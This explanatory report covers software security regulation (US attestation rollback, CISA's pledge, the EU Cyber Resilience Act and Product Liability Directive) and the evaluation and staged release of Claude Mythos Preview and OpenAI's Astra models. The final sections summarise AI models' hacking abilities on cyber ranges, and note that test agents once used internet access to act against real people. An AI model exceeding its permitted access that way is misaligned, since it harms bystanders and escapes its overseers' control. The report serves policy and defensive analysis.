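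The 21% is less damning than it looks, because many firms now release software several times a day and human testers could not examine every version. Among firms that release that often, 84% said the findings of penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system with permission, were often or always out of date by the time they arrived, compared with 26% of firms that release monthly or less. The meaning of the 21% also depends heavily on what respondents understood by "validate", since an automatic scan of every release costs much less than a proper penetration test. The finding about authority is more worrying because companies choose who may stop a launch, however quickly they release software.

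Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, surveyed 455 security leaders and practitioners and combined the answers with five years of its own test results. More than half of the leaders said their company consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, compared with about one in seven practitioners, according to Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products*. Cobalt's Joe Brinkley attributed the gap to dashboards that show leaders a compliance score while engineers face a backlog of alerts, many of which may not matter. Because an executive signed the federal form, an honest chief executive could have attested to a process that the engineers knew was not working.

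Cobalt also found that about a third of the flaws its testers found in AI features were high-risk, compared with about one in eight in other software. Companies had fixed only 38.4% of the serious flaws in AI features, nearly double the previous year's rate but still the lowest of any type of system. One reason is that the flaw is often in the model, so the vendor has to wait for the model's supplier to fix it.

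### Burdens and free riders

OMB's complaint about the form is partly justified. An attestation covers a company's process, and a company with a good process can still ship a serious flaw. Filling in forms also takes time from people who could be fixing code. But the memo contains no evidence on either point, and the common form had been in use for less than two years, which is little time to show whether it worked.

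The industry's better-prepared members, at least, did not find the form very burdensome. Steve Lipner directs SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already, and suppliers only had to state that they followed the practices. SAFECode's main concern had been that the form covered too little of the NIST framework. A small supplier with no such programme would have found the form much harder, but agencies also have most reason to worry about that supplier's software.

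Lipner's stronger point is that one signature covered the entire government. If each agency writes its own requirements, suppliers must prepare a separate package for each, and agencies must use scarce expertise to draft the requirements. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster also expected the new approach to create more uncertainty for sellers. The change was meant to reduce paperwork but could easily increase it, unless most agencies ask for nothing.

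An executive order that President Biden signed in January 2025 would have strengthened the attestation form by requiring suppliers to submit supporting evidence, and CISA would have checked a sample of it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Trump administration dropped the plan to write the attestation process into federal procurement rules. It then faulted the remaining process for rewarding compliance over security. Checking a sample of the evidence would have addressed that complaint directly, though it would have meant more work for suppliers and for CISA, which was about to shrink.

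An unverified pledge has a different weakness. A company that signs and does nothing gets the same listing as one that spends the money to rebuild its sign-in system. A company that reports its flaws properly may even look worse in CVE records. CISA warned that a signer's count of published flaws could rise in the short term as its reporting improved. A competitor that doesn't report its flaws keeps a clean-looking record. This matters only as far as buyers pay attention to the list, and there is little sign that signing won anyone much business. If buyers ignore the list, though, they also don't reward the companies that did the work.

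CISA encourages software buyers to make security a condition of their contracts and to ask, for example, which classes of vulnerability a vendor has eliminated. The security firm Bright Defense, in *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, advises treating a vendor's signature on the pledge as a reason to start a review rather than as a pass. The federal government, as the largest buyer, could do the most. In 2026, after OMB had dropped the government's existing baseline for software purchases, the Washington think tank CSIS, in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, urged the government to work with AI companies on a baseline and to raise it as attackers improve.

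Smaller customers have no such leverage. A dentist's office can't negotiate the terms when it buys an operating system, and CISA acknowledges that consumers and small businesses carry a disproportionate share of the security burden. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the security obligation on whoever sells the product, so it doesn't rely on these customers to bargain.

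## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: testing as a condition of sale

The Cyber Resilience Act makes security a legal condition of sale in the European Union for almost any product containing software. Unlike CISA's pledge, which carried no penalty, the law can bar a company that ignores it from selling its product in all 27 member countries. The law, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), came into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The requirements for products start on 11 December 2027.

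### Which products it covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. These include operating systems, phone apps, routers, toys and baby monitors. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that companies outside the EU, including British and American ones, must comply if they place products on the EU market, even if they have no office there. Medical devices and some other goods with their own security rules are exempt.

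Most online services fall outside the Act. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026) quotes European Commission guidance that software running remotely is not a product merely because users can access it. The Act does cover a maker's own remote processing if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A chatbot on a website would therefore generally fall outside the Act, but the same company's phone app would be covered, along with the servers it depends on. The company would have to show only that the app is safe from attack. Whether the model behind the app could help someone attack other systems is a matter for the EU AI Act.

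### From risk assessment to CE mark

A maker starts with a written assessment of the product's security risks, which must cover how, where and for how long people are likely to use the product. The maker then works out which of 13 required properties apply. If it considers one irrelevant, it must justify the omission in its technical documentation.

The first property is that the product reaches the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Several others resemble the goals of CISA's pledge. The product must come with secure default settings, accept security updates and, where applicable, install them automatically unless the user opts out. It must also control access, protect the data it stores or sends, give attackers as few ways in as possible, and record relevant activity.

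Most products contain other people's code, much of it open source, which anyone may read, use and change. The maker must check that these components don't weaken the product's security, and must list them in a machine-readable software bill of materials. The list need only cover "top-level dependencies", the components that the product uses directly, so it could omit a flawed component that one of those components relies on.

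The Act's one-line rule on testing requires makers to apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security and leaves the method and frequency to their judgment. Their technical documentation must include the test reports, so a regulator can see what they did. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail in "harmonised standards". The law presumes that a product built to one of these complies with the requirements the standard covers. The standards have fallen behind schedule, and in July 2026 the Commission published a draft amendment that would give the standards bodies two more months to meet that year's deadlines, according to *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, a private guide to the law.

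Once the documentation is complete, the product goes through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements. Who performs the check depends on the product. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods, and must keep the paperwork for at least ten years.

| Category | Examples | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anything not on the Act's lists, such as a photo editor | The maker |
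| Important, class I | Operating systems, browsers, password managers, routers, smart door locks | The maker, if it fully applies a recognised standard or certification scheme; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A certification scheme, if the Commission requires one; otherwise the same as class II |

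Governments authorise the outside bodies, known as notified bodies. In one version of the check, the body studies the product's design and documents and examines samples of its critical parts. In another, it assesses the maker's whole quality system. The delay to the standards matters most in class I, where a maker with no finished standard to follow, such as a router maker, cannot assess itself and must find a notified body. The Act requires member states to "strive" to have enough of these bodies by 11 December 2026.

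Most products will thus carry a CE mark based on their makers' own declarations, much as the American attestation form relied on an executive's signature. But European regulators can later demand the evidence behind a declaration. They must also run coordinated "sweeps" of particular types of product, in which inspectors may buy goods under a false identity. If a maker doesn't correct its breaches, regulators can order the product off the market.

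### What the maker owes after the sale

The maker has to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time than that. Buyers must be able to see the end date when they buy. During that period the maker must:

- fix flaws "without delay" and normally supply security updates free of charge
- keep security fixes separate from new features where it can, so that customers can take one without the other
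- publish details of each flaw once a fix is available, though it may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix
- have a policy on coordinated disclosure and an address where outsiders can report flaws.

Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. A software maker may limit its fixes to the newest version if users of older versions can upgrade for free and without buying new equipment.

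These duties apply to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027. Older products are exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them after that date. The date has not changed so far. EU authorities repeated it on 5 November 2026, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026), and the July draft concerned only the timetable for the standards. The rules for appointing notified bodies have applied since 11 June 2026. The only other part already in force is the reporting duty, which also covers older products.

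### Reporting an exploited flaw

A maker must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security, such as a break-in to the system that sends out its updates. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone has used it maliciously. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* notes that a zero-day with no sign of an attack does not trigger the duty to report.

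The deadlines start when the maker becomes "aware", which under the Commission's guidance means reasonably certain after a prompt initial assessment. Suppose a router maker with an annual turnover of €2 billion gets a worrying call from a customer on a Friday morning. At 3 p.m. that day, its engineers conclude that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of its routers, and ten days later they have a fix.

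| Time since the maker became aware | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| 24 hours (Saturday, 3 p.m.) | Send an early warning that lists the EU countries where it knows the router is available |
| 72 hours (Monday, 3 p.m.) | Describe in general terms the product, the flaw and the attack, with any steps it has taken and any that users can take |
| 10 days | Release the fix, which starts the clock for the final report |
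| 24 days | Send the final report, with the flaw's severity and impact, details of the fix and anything it knows about the attacker |

The maker must also tell affected users, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for this. If the maker is too slow, the authorities may warn users instead. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same as for an exploited flaw, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. If a maker never finds a fix or workaround for an exploited flaw, its final report never comes due, though authorities can ask for interim reports.

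The largest possible fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €600 million, and for this company it comes to €50 million. A sales ban could cost more, and regulators may impose one on top of a fine. If the company earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, five weeks off the market would cost it about €48 million in sales.

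Authorities probably cannot impose that fine yet. As worded, the Act applies the €50 million ceiling from 11 December 2027. Only the reporting article and the chapter on notified bodies apply earlier, and neither contains the fines. However, Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* and vendors' advisers treat late reports as already punishable.

The awareness rule also gives makers a reason not to staff their support desks out of hours. According to the same Mondaq article, they need not staff them at weekends, and the clock does not start while a message that arrived out of hours goes unnoticed. A company with a night shift may therefore face an earlier deadline than one without. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, who runs the firm Copla, still recommends having someone on call with the authority to start the clock and a working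 login for the reporting site. Bakas worries more about old products, because a maker that has lost track of who runs its 2020 models can't warn those customers and may hear of an attack only after they do.

### The first three months

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the reporting site on the day the reporting duty began. A manufacturer files each report once, with the national incident response team of the country where it mainly makes its product-security decisions, and that team passes the report on to its counterparts wherever the product is available. A report to the wrong country's team may not count. The first version of the site is only in English, and staff must type each report into a web form because other software cannot submit one, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The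 site will not accept voluntary reports, including those of near misses, until a later version.

Dan Jones, an adviser at the security company Tanium, wrote in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the deadline "passed quietly". He complains that at many suppliers the engineers who write the 24-hour early warning are also the ones trying to fix the flaw. This is a fair objection to the 72-hour notification, which takes some investigation, but a weaker one to the early warning, which needs to contain little more than the product and a list of countries.

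The first big test came within weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reported that on 11 October attackers tampered with the controllers of supermarket refrigerators in France and elsewhere, setting some as high as 50°C, and that a second wave followed on 1 November. Kosmo's *Nach Hackerangriffen auf Kühlanlagen* (2026) reported that the attackers hit about 700 French sites, and supermarkets in at least twelve European countries over the two months. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Iran denied it.

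The controllers came from the manufacturers Danfoss and Copeland. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets* said investigators had not publicly established how the attackers got in. The makers probably had to file a report regardless of the method, since the Act defines both "vulnerability" and "severe incident" broadly. But reports go to the authorities, not the public, so outsiders can't readily check whether or how quickly the makers filed. On 5 November ENISA, the Commission and three other EU bodies reminded manufacturers of the duty to report, perhaps because reports were scarce or perhaps as a matter of routine. ENISA's first analysis of the reports and the Commission's review of the site are not due until September 2028.

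The security company Censys found that the number of these controllers visible on the internet fell by 53% after the attacks, presumably because owners or service firms disconnected them. The Act's product requirements won't oblige anyone to make the rest safer, because controllers already in shops will stay exempt after December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, and refrigeration equipment lasts a long time.

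### "No known exploitable vulnerabilities" when AI does the searching

The EU finished the text of the Act in 2024, when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person a lot of time. In 2026 an AI tool may produce hundreds of candidate flaws in a week. The Five Eyes agencies had warned that the gap between discovery and attack was shrinking, and ENISA now says it is approaching zero, according to Antena 3's *După frigidere, urmează electrocasnicele*. The Commission responded that models with such abilities make it more urgent to apply the Act quickly and correctly, The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands* reported. That argument supports the duty to fix flaws after sale, but it less clearly supports a ban on selling anything with a known flaw.

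The ban is reasonable because it covers only exploitable flaws, meaning those an attacker could use effectively in practical conditions. For example, a maker might scan a new router's code shortly before launch and get 300 findings, many of them bugs that no attacker can reach. If one in ten is exploitable, the engineers have 30 to fix, and a team that fixes ten a week will launch three weeks late. By then a better AI model may have found more. These numbers are invented, but any maker that scans seriously will face a similar calculation.

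"Known" is harder to interpret, because a maker that never looks for flaws knows of none. On its own, the rule would therefore favor makers that don't look. The duty to test effectively and regularly is meant to prevent this, and a maker whose only evidence is an empty test report would have trouble defending that report. As AI scanning gets cheaper, it also becomes harder to argue that testing without it is "effective". Regulators can't rule on that point until the requirements apply, and the unfinished standards may settle it first. Outsiders can run the same tools on a finished product and report what they find, which makes the flaws known even if the maker never looked for them.

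The rule still works as a ban on knowingly selling a dangerous product. The CE mark will mean only that the maker knew of no serious flaws when the product went on sale. How the rule treats updates matters more in practice. After the sale, makers fix flaws according to risk, so they can fix the worst first. If every patch counted as a new product, one unfixed flaw could hold up the repairs for others. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, raised concerns about the draft guidance in April 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) reports that the final version reduces the risk that routine security fixes bring disproportionate paperwork.

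The reporting duty remains more manageable when discoveries surge, because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using. A maker whose scanner finds 300 bugs has nothing to report until someone exploits one of them. But as attackers get faster at exploiting newly discovered flaws, more of those bugs will become reportable.

### Open-source developers and small firms

When the Commission proposed the law in 2022, open-source developers objected that it could treat volunteers as manufacturers. Someone who wrote a component in their spare time and gave it away might have owed a risk assessment and years of support to the companies that used it. Some developers might have withdrawn their code from Europe.

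The final law applies these duties to free and open-source software only if its maker monetises it, for example by charging for it or by demanding personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have none of these duties. Donations don't count as monetisation unless they are really a price, and the Mondaq article on the guidance gives the example of a donation that users must make to get updates.

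A company that builds a free component into its product must check the component, report any flaws it finds to the maintainers, and repair its own product. If it writes a fix for the component, it must share the fix with the maintainers.

The law also created a category called the "open-source software steward" for organisations that give sustained support to projects that businesses rely on. A foundation behind a project like the web language PHP would probably qualify. From December 2027 stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators and report exploited flaws in projects they help to develop, but regulators cannot fine them. Makers of open-source products on the "important" lists may also assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation.

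These changes address the fear of liability but do less about workload. Thousands of companies will now have a legal duty to report flaws to maintainers, many of whom are unpaid, and AI tools will find many flaws for them to report. The Act does not require companies to pay for maintainers' time. Maintainers' best protection is the duty to share fixes, but it applies only to companies that have written one.

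Small firms face a different problem, since much of the cost is fixed. A company of ten people needs a risk assessment, a component list and a technical file just as a company of ten thousand does. Its maximum fine is also €15 million, which for many small firms is more than a year's turnover, although regulators must take size into account. The lawmakers made several concessions:

- Firms that count as micro or small under EU definitions, which means fewer than 50 staff, face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.
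- They can use a simplified form for the technical documentation.
- Outside bodies must reduce their fees for smaller companies.
- National response teams must run a helpdesk for reporting.

The European Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026 with 67 practical examples, many aimed at smaller companies, according to its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance came out less than seven weeks before the reporting duty began and runs to more than 80 pages, so a firm with no lawyer may not find it much help. Small firms can still be fined for missing the 72-hour deadline, and a company with 60 staff can also be fined for missing the first deadline.

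### The Product Liability Directive and what a claimant must show

People harmed by an insecure product will usually seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, because fines under the Cyber Resilience Act do not compensate anyone. The EU adopted the directive on the same day as the Act, and it replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use online, so it covers many services that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. It exempts free software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

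A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its cybersecurity. Damage includes injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of property or data, but not property or data used only for work. Only individuals can claim, so a supermarket could not use the directive to recover the cost of its spoiled food. A customer who fell ill from eating that food could claim, at least if the controller was new enough to be covered.

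Proving a defect in somebody else's code is difficult, so the directive eases the burden of proof. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. From December 2027 those rules could well include the Cyber Resilience Act's, which would let claimants rely on a breach of the Act. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

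Makers keep some defences, including that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may abolish this defence in some circumstances. AI scanners weaken it, because a maker will struggle to call a flaw undiscoverable if a widely available model finds it in an afternoon. A maker also cannot escape liability on the grounds that the flaw appeared after the sale if it could have supplied a security update and did not. It remains fully liable to the victim even when a hacker's attack contributed to the damage.

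A person might buy one of the €2 billion company's new routers in 2027 and lose a decade of family photographs to an intruder. They can probably show that the router had an unpatched flaw, since the maker will have had to report it and tell its users. They can also show what they lost, and perhaps what a recovery service charged. It will be harder to show that the intruder got in through the router rather than through a reused password or a malicious email, because few households keep the records needed to prove it.

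## Claude Mythos Preview: testing a model and then withholding it

The Cyber Resilience Act covers flaws in the products a company sells, but it has no rule for a product that can find flaws in other companies' products. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced such a product, Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose hacking ability had worried its own testers. Anthropic said it would not offer the model to the public. It would first give access to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

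### How to test a model's hacking ability

Developers and government testers rely on four methods.

| Method | What happens | What success shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzles, called "capture the flag" | The model breaks into a small, deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text | The model has one particular skill | Whether it can combine skills; it may also remember published answers from its training data |
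| Simulated networks, called cyber ranges | The model works through many linked steps to take over a mock company's computers | It can carry a long attack through to the end | Most ranges have no defenders, so the model pays no price for being noisy |
| Search for unknown flaws | The model examines real, current software | It can do something new, since nobody had published the answer | How many flaws it overlooked, and whether attackers could use those it found |
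| Trials with experts | Specialists check the model's work, or people attempt tasks with and without its help | Its findings are sound, or it makes people more capable | Trials are slow and small, and the result depends on who takes part |

With all four, testers learn more from a success than from a failure. If a model takes over a network, testers know it can take over that one, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more time, more money or better tools.

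### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the model, says Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles in a standard set on each of ten tries, so the puzzles were no longer a useful test. A harder benchmark gives the model descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software and asks it to reproduce them. Mythos Preview scored 83% on this benchmark, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

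The models differed most in writing exploits. Anthropic gave them a collection of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser, whose makers had since fixed the flaws, and asked for working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. According to the system card, the test consisted of 250 attempts, which would put Mythos Preview's success rate at about 72%.

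Nearly all the successes behind that number used the same two flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that separates a hijacked web page from the rest of the computer. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. It could exploit four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that this ability to build complete attacks had concerned Anthropic most.

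To search real code for flaws, Anthropic ran many copies of the model on machines cut off from the internet and pointed each copy at a different part of a program. The model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

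Outside experts checked 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this to more than a thousand critical flaws, "if these results hold". They may not hold, because Anthropic sends its experts the most serious reports first, which probably made the sample unrepresentative.

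The cyber chapter has no controlled trial comparing people working with and without the model, although the biology chapter has two. The closest evidence is an anecdote about Anthropic engineers with no formal security training, who asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. If that is at all typical, it matters more than the puzzle scores, because most people have no security training.

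Unnamed outside testers also reported a limit. The model found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox.

### What the British government's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's model-testing body, ran its own evaluation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

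AISI's more demanding test was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was still improving when it reached the token limit.

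Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 30% rate would be useful to an attacker who can retry, since three independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert defenders. AISI's test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

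A second network, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten and Cooling Tower in three. The commentary *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* called the gap between the version AISI first saw and the final one substantial. Government testers often get an early version of a model, so their findings can be out of date by the time customers get the finished one.

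In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too.

The tests also became harder to run safely. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and redesigned the evaluations, and by 1 October it could resume most of them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

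AISI's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Unlike the earlier networks, it has no planted route to the target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the network. Two OpenAI models solved it in November.

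| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that helped the models: a misconfigured router that let them reach internal servers directly, a disabled Windows protection, and the absence of any human or AI response team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also thought the newest models could, and perhaps probably can, break into some British organisations without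 help.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic called its access scheme Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They may use the model only for security work, such as scanning their own code and the open-source code they depend on.

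Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) commits up to $100 million in usage credits, enough to pay for about 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD one. Once the credits are used up, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic monitors how partners use the model but does not block them. Its detectors sort worrying requests into three groups:

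- uses that are almost never innocent, such as building self-spreading malware
- uses that are sometimes innocent but could do serious damage, such as writing exploits
- uses that are mostly innocent, such as looking for flaws.

In models it sells to everyone, Anthropic planned to block the first group and most of the second. A vetted defender may have good reason to write an exploit, such as proving that a flaw is real, but software cannot easily tell that defender from a criminal who makes the same request. When Anthropic expanded the project in June, it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that general access would need far stronger safeguards than it or, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

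Anthropic widened access through staged release, in which selected users get a model first and everyone else gets it later or never. In June, about 150 organisations in 15 countries joined the original 50 or so, CyberScoop reported. In August, Anthropic offered a successor model to more security teams and added $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three access tiers, each with its own level of blocking.

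### What the developers' own rules require

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require any of this, as a footnote in the Anthropic system card states. The policy sets out how the company handles dangerous models, and the card assesses four risks under it: two concerning chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their makers' intentions, and AI that speeds up AI research. Hacking is not among them, and the policy would not have stopped Anthropic from selling Mythos Preview to everyone.

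Anthropic had also just loosened the policy. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitment to pause, a promise to stop when safeguards lagged behind a model's dangers even if rivals carried on. The argument for removing it is that a careful developer that stops alone gives the lead to less careful ones. The argument against is that the promise only matters when rivals are racing ahead, which is when Anthropic dropped it. In November, the organisers of a critical statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, cited the decision. Under the new policy Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. If it releases a much more capable model, it must publicly explain how that model changes the analysis, but it does not have to delay the release.

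OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two cyber thresholds. A model is rated "High" if it could remove the main obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter. It is rated "Critical" if it can attack well-defended systems in new ways with little human direction. Under the version OpenAI published in April 2025, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

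Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber level when it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Reaching that level triggers a review of the safeguards before an outside launch. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Google combines automated tests with specialists who try to defeat a model's protections, and that most such testing still happens inside the companies.

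Crossing a risk threshold does not determine whether a developer releases a model. OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical, according to Diario TI, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in mid-November with safeguards on. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview even though it had no cyber threshold. Through its framework, OpenAI at least tells outsiders in advance what it considers dangerous, but it still rates its own models and decides when its safeguards are good enough.

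### OpenAI's restricted access

OpenAI also adopted a form of selective access. In December 2025 it warned that coming models might reach High, after its models' scores on capture-the-flag tests had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that the company was preparing a "trusted access" programme for qualifying defenders. The programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026. By the summer OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised for security work, with selected users, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*.

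OpenAI sells its general model widely with the dangerous uses blocked, and relaxes the blocks for people it has vetted. Anthropic at first withheld the whole model. OpenAI's approach excludes far fewer legitimate users but relies much more on the blocks, because anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak. Anthropic's October tiers, which block less for vetted users, moved it some way towards OpenAI's system.

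### Whether the head start is worth having

Carlini and colleagues argued for giving defenders access first. Tools that find flaws have usually helped defenders more in the end. Automated crash-testing tools, which people first feared would benefit attackers, are now a standard part of securing open-source software. The danger is the transition, when attackers may use a new tool faster than vendors can fix what it finds. A restricted release is meant to shorten that period.

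Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders some time, though not a lot. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close enough to Mythos Preview that AISI mentioned both as having beaten its trend. In November, seven months after the announcement, the public could use a model that had solved a harder network than any Mythos Preview had faced. An ordinary attacker would still have to get past that model's safeguards to use this ability. Open-weight models lack this protection because anyone can download them and train the safeguards out. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reported at the time of the June expansion that Anthropic estimated models with Mythos-level hacking skills could become more common within six to twelve months. The NCSC expects the ability shown on Zero Energy to reach open-weight models during 2027.

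Having months to fix flaws helps Apple or Google, which can update a browser for most users within days, but it helps much less with a supermarket's refrigeration controllers, which may never get an update. The time helps software makers only as far as they use it, and by November they had fixed just a small fraction of the flaws the project had found.

The choice of partners is harder to defend. All eleven outside launch partners are based in the United States. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and gained a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. Hospitals, small software firms and most governments had to depend on the partners to fix the products they use. The June expansion partly addressed this by adding energy, water and health organisations, and participants reportedly included Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. But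 each added organisation is another place from which access could leak, so Anthropic cannot make the scheme fairer by widening access without also making it less secure.

A lack of money also excludes people. Mythos Preview kept doing better as AISI spent more, so the software engineer Drew Breunig argued that a defender must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. On that view, a volunteer project would lose to any well-funded gang. Willison (2026) relayed the argument in a post titled "Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now", a reference to the computing race between Bitcoin's operators.

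The argument is too pessimistic in one respect, because a fixed flaw stays fixed and one repair protects every user against every attacker. The defender also has the source code, which attackers of commercial software often lack. The argument is stronger for software that changes constantly, since each new version needs another search. Anthropic's credits for open-source projects address this problem directly, but only for as long as the company chooses to pay for them.

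Restricting Mythos Preview looks right only when compared with an immediate public launch without reliable blocks, which was the realistic alternative in April.

### When the model suspects a test

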